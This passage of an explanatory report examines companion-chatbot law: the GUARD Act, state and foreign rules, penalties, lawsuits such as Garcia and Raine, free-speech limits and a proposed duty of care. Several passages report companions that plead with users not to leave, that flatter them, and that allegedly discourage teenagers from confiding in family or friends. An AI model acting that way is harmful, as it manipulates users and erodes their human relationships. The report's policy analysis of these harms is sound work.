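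A companion app clearly fits the definition, but a tutor that can discuss only its subject does not. ChatGPT is harder to classify. When it comforts a user who describes a break-up, it engages with an emotional disclosure, but a court would have to decide whether it does so in a way that simulates a relationship. OpenAI might respond by verifying every user's age, or by offering minors a version that declines such conversations. That version could change the subject when a child wanted to talk about her parents' divorce.

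The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. Users could do this with identification, a bank or credit card account, an operating system or app store account based on verified identification, or another commercially reasonable method. Typing in a birth date would not be enough on its own. Operators would have to repeat the verification periodically, limit and encrypt the data, and never sell it. Adults would need an account to use a companion.

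The current text also drops the original requirement for a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is AI. It would still require a notice at the start of each conversation for users of all ages. The bill does not require a companion to respect an adult's friendships or let an adult leave without pressure.

The GUARD Act was on the Senate calendar after the committee reported it, but it had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill includes a different measure by Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin, which concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation.

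### Laws in force or enacted

The table covers the main companion chatbot laws discussed here, as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Starts | Products | Ages | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | AI companions | All | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | All; special rules for minors end in January 2027 | Injured users |
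| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Services with continuing emotional interaction | All; stricter under 18 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots | All; stricter under 18 | Attorney general and users |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots | All; stricter under 18 | Users |
| New York, S 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Most chatbots with ongoing, adaptive replies | Under 18, and anyone unchecked | Attorney general |
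| California, SB 1119 | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July | Same as SB 243 | Under 18, or all users if the operator does not check age | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the start date for two further laws, in Idaho and Nebraska. New York banned AI companions for minors on social media platforms in a separate measure passed with its 2026 budget, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

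Counts of state laws differ because trackers include different kinds of laws. The late-August version of the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states. Tobey and colleagues count 12 of these states as having companion chatbot laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The other three, Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, have narrower chatbot laws. Later signings in California and New York added laws but no new states. Public Citizen also lists two enacted Tennessee laws that Gluck and Fryc leave out, so at least 16 states have some kind of chatbot law.

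### Other federal bills and the threat to state laws

Congress has several other proposals. The House passed a children's online safety package by 267 to 117 in June 2026. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package omits a duty that senators call essential, the duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The package does include a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, but this does little for offline relationships.

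A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots, setting up a clash with the House, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act had cleared committee by late August. The digital rights group EFF opposes it, and Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress choosing a single approach for all parents.

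Two newer proposals deal more directly with relationships. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) quotes Curtis on the danger of "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence". A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit romantic interactions with children and require safeguards for parents, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Neither had become law by early December.

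Congress could also weaken protection by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

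The position had shifted by December 2026, when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that none of three major proposals on advanced AI, including one from Trahan, would override stronger state laws. The GUARD Act also preserves state laws that are at least as protective. Nearly all US rules on isolation, flattery and emotional reliance are state laws, so a federal law that replaced them with age checks and AI notices would leave children with fewer protections for their friendships.

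### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

The EU's AI Act has no rules specifically for companion relationships. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 50 requires operators to tell people they are talking to AI unless this is obvious.

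The Act addresses relationships only indirectly, through manipulation and its consequences. A regulator could argue that a companion caused significant harm if it talked a lonely man into cutting off his family. Applying the ban to a pleasant chatbot whose user gradually confided less in his sister would be much harder.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap. The European Commission has been preparing it to deal with manipulative interfaces and addictive design, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text before it could protect users. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

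The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act focuses on illegal content and material harmful to children. It covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. The Act can cover an app where people publish chatbot characters for others to use, but it may not cover a private companion that neither searches the web nor lets users share content. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not stop a chatbot from telling a child that it understands her better than her friends do.

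Australia regulates AI companions more directly, but its rules also focus on content and age. Industry codes enforced by the eSafety Commissioner since March 2026 require services to keep minors away from sexually explicit material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, with age assurance for higher-risk companions. Australia's separate minimum age of 16 for social media applies to services where users interact with one another, so it does not generally exclude children from one-to-one chatbots. A companion could comply with the codes even if a 14-year-old user confided in no one else.

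### What protection adults have

For adults in the United States, laws such as California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47 mostly require AI companions to disclose that they are AI and to help users in emergencies. Washington's list of manipulative techniques protects only minors, so it would not cover the tactics De Freitas and colleagues tested on adults, which companions use to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

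The age rules in California and New York can protect some adults by accident. If a Californian operator chooses not to check ages, it is also banned from encouraging emotional reliance in adult users or discouraging them from taking breaks. In New York, adults whose ages haven't been checked get the restricted persona. These protections end once the operator establishes that the user is an adult, even if the user would prefer to keep them.

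Legislators have begun to consider broader protection. Public Citizen lists a Virginia bill, carried over to 2027, that would curb emotional dependence among all users. According to Public Citizen's summary, one Tennessee law makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. China's rules on inducing dependence and on letting users leave already cover users of every age.

Extending a rule on leaving to American adults would have almost no downside for them. Operators would not need to check anyone's age, because the same rule would apply to everyone. The case for time limits or removing memory is much weaker for adults.

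According to Latham & Watkins, Article 15 of China's rules requires operators to guide older people on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age can also protect older people. The American laws in the table have no separate tier for them, so an isolated 80-year-old has the same protection as a 30-year-old with many friends.

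Most older people can decide for themselves, so treating them all like children would be insulting and could take away useful company. A person with dementia may need more help, such as a relative or carer they chose earlier who can adjust the settings. Public agencies that buy companions can set conditions in their contracts without waiting for a new law. For example, New York's Office for the Aging could require in its contract for the ElliQ robot that it never discourage visits and always stop talking when asked.

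## Enforcement, liability and free speech

An agency that buys AI companions for older people can enforce its contract by refusing to pay. Enforcing a statute is harder because someone has to bring a case, prove a breach and win a penalty larger than what the operator earned from the breach. In the United States, the operator can also argue that the statute violates the right to free speech.

### Who can act, and what they must show

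| Law | Who can act | What they must show | What the operator risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S 9051-B | Attorney general | The operator gave a forbidden feature to a minor or to someone whose age it had not checked | Up to $25,000 per violation; shutdown of the chatbot; destruction of data |
| California, SB 1119 | Attorney general and local public prosecutors | A negligent or intentional violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, or $15,000 if intentional |
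| California, SB 1119 | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | A violation that caused actual harm | Damages, legal costs and a court order |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Attorney general | The operator failed to take reasonable measures | Up to $7,500 per violation; a court order |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Injured users | The same failure, and an injury to their business or property | Damages, legal costs and a court order |
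| China, Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | A violation of the Measures | Warnings, suspension, fines of up to RMB 200,000 and an order to stop the service |

New York's attorney general does not have to prove that a child suffered. Levy mentions only the attorney general as a possible plaintiff, so a family whose complaint the office ignored would have to rely on another law.

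California lets more people enforce its rules. Under the final text of SB 1119, a local prosecutor's office keeps the penalties it wins, which gives it a reason to take on cases. Children can sue over violations of the rules on default settings and on what a chatbot may say, but not over a poor risk assessment or a missing audit. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".

Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, according to the law firm Hunton. That act lets private individuals sue only for injury to their business or property. For example, a girl's parents could try to recover money she spent on virtual gifts, but she could not sue over losing touch with a friend.

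Chinese regulators can also act through app stores. Latham & Watkins explains that operators must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that operators have done this, and can refuse to list an app or remove it if they find violations.

### Whether the penalties outweigh the gain

Suppose a companion's pleas keep a child on a free app for an extra hour every day. If advertising earns one cent an hour, as in the example of the two invented companies, the operator gains $3.65 a year. If the pleas instead keep her paying $10 a month, it gains $120. Breaking California's rule through negligence would then pay only if the chance of a maximum penalty for that child were below:

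$3.65 ÷ $5,000 ≈ 0.07% for the advertising company

$120 ÷ $5,000 = 2.4% for the subscription company

California's penalty is therefore large enough if prosecutors discover violations reasonably often. They may not, because the conversations are private and smaller companies are exempt from audits until 2032. A court can also impose less than the maximum. But a small operator that prosecutors catch could owe more than it earns in a year. The average companion app earns about $356,000 a year, and maximum penalties for 72 children would exceed that.

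New York's $25,000 penalty is larger, but the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. An operator that offered a virtual girlfriend to 1,000 minors might owe up to $25 million if each minor counted as a separate violation, or $25,000 if the character counted as a single violation. Washington's $7,500 penalty raises the same question. California largely avoids it by counting affected children.

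China's fines are too small to offset what a large company gains from a violation. The maximum is about $30,000, which is a little over four hours of revenue for Character.AI at the $5.3 million it took in during August 2026. That maximum applies only when a violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. Other violations can be fined up to RMB 100,000, but only if the case is serious or the operator refuses to correct the problem.

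The power to stop a service is a much stronger deterrent, but a regulator may hesitate to use it in response to clingy messages, partly because users who depend on the companion would suddenly lose it. Suspending new registrations is a useful intermediate step that slows the company's growth without cutting off existing users.

Fines under Australia's online safety code can reach AUD 49.9 million, according to *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and disgorgement (the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct), according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. To calculate the profit from a manipulative feature, a court would need evidence such as the company's own tests of how long the feature kept people online.

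### How product liability applies to a chatbot

Families can sue without relying on a chatbot law. The law firm Baker McKenzie says these suits typically combine product liability and negligence claims, and sometimes include others such as wrongful death or infliction of emotional distress.

Product liability lets people recover for injuries from a defective product even if the maker intended no harm. Courts commonly use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The other weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually including whether the company could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. A plaintiff can also argue that the company failed to warn users of a danger. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company did not take reasonable care.

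Research on AI companions could help plaintiffs show that a safer design was available. The companion app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 simulated goodbyes, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found reserved chatbots about as helpful as warm ones. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the less safe design caused the injury.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

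Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas the app expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a companion, because much of its design is how it talks.

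The case never reached a jury. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported a settlement agreement "in principle" in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The settlements may have compensated the families, but they did not resolve whether the companion's design was defective.

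Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims must compete with its other creditors. Large damages do little to deter an operator that is already running out of money.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, encouraging a dependence that ended in their son's death. They later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had instructed the model to "never end the conversation" during discussions of self-harm, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. If this is true, the family could argue that a safer design would have helped Adam reach a person, though simply ending a conversation with someone in danger would not be safer.

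The Raine case was still pending in August 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including Raine, to be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

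### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

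Arizona's suit bears most directly on offline relationships. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports the suit's allegation that ChatGPT invites teenagers to confide in it and sometimes discourages them from confiding in their parents, their friends or the authorities. Because the states rely on general consumer protection law, they can argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety without proving that a particular teenager lost a friend. Kentucky had already sued an AI companion company, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes that complaint as a template for other states.

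OpenAI says it has built strong protections for teenagers and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may predate August, when the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. Evidence about an older version could still justify a penalty, but a judge would need to know how the current product behaves before ordering new safeguards.

A settlement could impose design duties that no legislature has passed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Such a settlement binds only the company that signs it, so OpenAI has a reasonable argument for common rules. New York and California are leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI that covers user engagement, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable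 users*.

### Why a lost friendship is harder to claim for

In the Raine case, ChatGPT's message about Adam's brother matters because it was part of the events that led to Adam's death. If Adam had lived but stopped confiding in his brother, his family would have had a much weaker claim.

American courts compensate people for physical injuries and the resulting suffering, but are more cautious about emotional harm on its own. A husband whose wife is badly hurt can often claim for the loss of her companionship, but her best friend usually can't. Most states have abolished the claim of "alienation of affections", which let a husband or wife sue an outsider for damaging the marriage.

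Courts have good reasons to be cautious. Friendships end for many reasons, and a trial over a lost friendship would expose the private lives of people who never used the chatbot. Any damages figure would be largely guesswork. The 14-year-old who gradually stopped confiding in her best friend would probably also be unable to show the serious emotional distress that California requires.

Fixed damages could solve part of this problem. California's SB 243 lets people injured by violations claim at least $1,000 for each, even if their actual loss is smaller. A legislature could set a similar amount for children whose chatbots told them to keep secrets from their parents. The child would have to prove only that the operator broke the rule, not the value of the damaged relationship. Many families would still not sue because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, litigation takes time and money and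 causes stress. Public enforcement is better suited to small harms that affect many children.

### Rules on operation and rules on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech. If a rule depends on what someone says, the government usually has to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Most rules fail this test. A rule that applies regardless of content faces an easier test. It must serve an important interest and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

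California's two-hour limit applies whatever a child is discussing, and an inspector can enforce it by measuring time. An official enforcing New York's ban on flattery has to read the message and decide whether the child deserved the praise. New York's ban on personal opinions is even more open to challenge, because the state would have to show a compelling interest in forbidding a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old that her second essay opening is stronger.

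Rules on how a product operates are less exposed to free speech challenges, but courts can still block them. In December 2024, a federal judge blocked a California restriction on when social media companies could send notifications to minors, even though the restriction applied regardless of what the notifications said. One problem was that other kinds of apps could still interrupt children at the same hours. An operator could make a similar argument against a time limit that covers AI companions but not video apps. SB 1119 is easier to defend than a complete ban on notifications or longer sessions because parents can change its defaults.

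Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that it is speech. The case settled before she or a higher court had to rule on the question.

Operators can reasonably argue that a companion's output is speech. People read it as language, developers shape a companion's personality the way novelists and game designers shape characters, and users have a right to receive information. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so protecting children does not justify every restriction.

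The main argument against free speech protection for a language model's output is that no person chooses to express each sentence it produces. States can also regulate deceptive commercial speech. If a companion tells a child that it is a real girl who will be lonely unless he buys her a gift, the statement is false and the company profits from it. Rules against such claims are therefore easier to defend than rules against praise or opinions.

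Current social media cases give some indication of how courts might decide challenges to chatbot laws. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, is challenging Arkansas laws on free speech grounds, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). One of the laws would prohibit design features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media. A ban on chatbot designs that cause emotional dependence would raise much the same issue, because such designs affect users largely through what they read.

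Ohio has had more success. In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, writing for the technology site Techdirt, argue that the judges relied on selected horror stories and ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are more complicated.

The Ohio ruling suggests that a court might more readily accept a law that keeps minors off companion apps than one that lists things a chatbot may not say. That would be odd, because excluding a teenager restricts far more speech than stopping a chatbot from pleading with her to stay when she says goodbye. A legislature that wants a narrow rule should base it on evidence about that specific conduct. The farewell experiments provide some evidence, but only for adults. The small average effects in the broader studies would only weakly support a general ban on flattery.

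### Notices and prompts as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel companies to speak. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit on 13 November against a state law requiring warnings on social media. NetChoice objects that the law would force websites to speak for the state. It is making the same argument in California (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). A court has already blocked a similar Colorado law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

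States can answer that companies have long had to print factual warnings on products. A notice that a chatbot is AI fits that tradition well because nobody disputes that fact. Shi and colleagues propose a sign-up warning that AI may reduce users' preference for human connection. This warning is more vulnerable to challenge because the evidence for it is preliminary.

A duty to direct users towards other people could face the same objection. If a law made every chatbot recite "Friends matter more than AI", an operator could fairly call that the state's message. A duty to take reasonable measures to offer practical help would have a better chance of surviving a challenge because the operator would choose the wording. It could still be challenged, since the state would be requiring the chatbot to raise a subject.

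### An open-ended duty of care

Lists of banned features are also weak because an operator can comply with every item and still make a companion that slowly replaces a user's friends. Fraser and colleagues argue that such lists treat the harm as a series of separate accidents. They attribute it to the power companies gain by controlling intimate relationships with millions of people, and to the money companies earn from users' reliance. They compare the social costs to pollution because families and public services bear them while the company keeps the revenue.

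One proposal would give operators a general duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The rules on specific risks would remain, but complying with them would not be enough to prove that an operator had met its duty.

A duty of care would help the girl whose companion never insulted her friends but was always available. If the operator's own research showed that teenagers who used the app every evening confided less in people after six months, the operator would have to respond, for example by testing a more reserved persona or a prompt to contact a friend. A list of banned phrases would let it ignore the finding. The duty could also protect adults, whom most American rules on isolation and dependence leave out.

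Companies would face considerable uncertainty. A duty to prevent foreseeable harm resembles negligence, which courts know how to apply. A duty to act in users' best interests is more demanding, and people disagree about what those interests are. A widower may want to talk to his companion every night, while his daughter thinks he should go out more. An operator would not know in advance whether a court would accept a weekly suggestion to go out as enough.

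Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object to unlimited liability. They note that the United Kingdom also began with a broad duty of care for online platforms, but such objections led it to adopt fairly specific rules that protect compliant companies. To avoid the same outcome, they suggest that regulators and industry develop guidance together and keep updating it. Courts could use established ideas such as reasonableness to limit the duty.

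A compromise would be to presume that an operator following current guidance has met its duty, unless it knew of a serious problem and did nothing. Operators would then have a definite standard to follow, but one that ignored serious problems found in its own research would still be liable. Operators would also be less likely to avoid every emotional subject for fear of a lawsuit. In the United States, a duty that depended on what a chatbot wrote would still face First Amendment challenges.

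### Lessons from family law

*AI Companions and Family Law*, by Columbia University law professor Clare Huntington, starts from the relationship, whereas product liability starts from a defective product and an injury. Huntington observes that family law already regulates close relationships. The state has an interest in encouraging good ones, because children and adults need them to flourish, and in reducing harm from abusive or neglectful ones. She argues that these interests extend to relationships with AI, since people can attach to a chatbot much as they do to a person.

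Huntington draws on family law for its principles, but does not want courts to treat chatbots as spouses. One principle is that the state often needs to correct an imbalance of power before someone can escape a harmful relationship. With an AI companion, the imbalance is between the user and the company. She also points out that therapists need a licence, while companies can sell therapeutic companions without passing a similar check. She expects rules to be more politically achievable in the states than in Congress, and for minors than for adults.

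Columbia University lists questions that regulators might ask under this approach, including whether users can detach from the companion, whether the company makes clear that the companion's empathy is synthetic, and whether safeguards prevent over-reliance and coercive or abusive intimacy. The question about detaching would cover both ordinary goodbyes and the break-ups that Chen and Hiniker's participants described.

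For offline relationships, the main benefit of drawing on family law would be its attention to patterns. A partner may discourage someone from seeing friends, read hostility into the friends' messages and become upset whenever the person goes out. Each incident may look minor, but together they are a familiar sign of abuse. A regulator could review months of companion conversations for similar patterns. Family law also offers a reason to value friendships and family ties in themselves, which product liability mostly lacks.

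But family law does not specify how much contact with other people is enough, or when comforting a lonely user starts to create over-reliance. Huntington suggests that AI companions may need a new legal category, but companies would not know what that category required until legislatures or courts defined it. Family courts can consider one household's circumstances at length, whereas an operator has to design a product for millions of users and knows about their families only from what those users type.

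The approach could also create conflicting duties. If the state has an interest in good relationships with AI, a user might argue that an operator should not suddenly remove a companion that has become important to her, even when the operator is trying to reduce her dependence on it. A legislature could require notice and a gradual change without giving the user a right to keep the companion. It would also have to decide which interest comes first when a companion makes a user happy but leaves her with less time and attention for her family.
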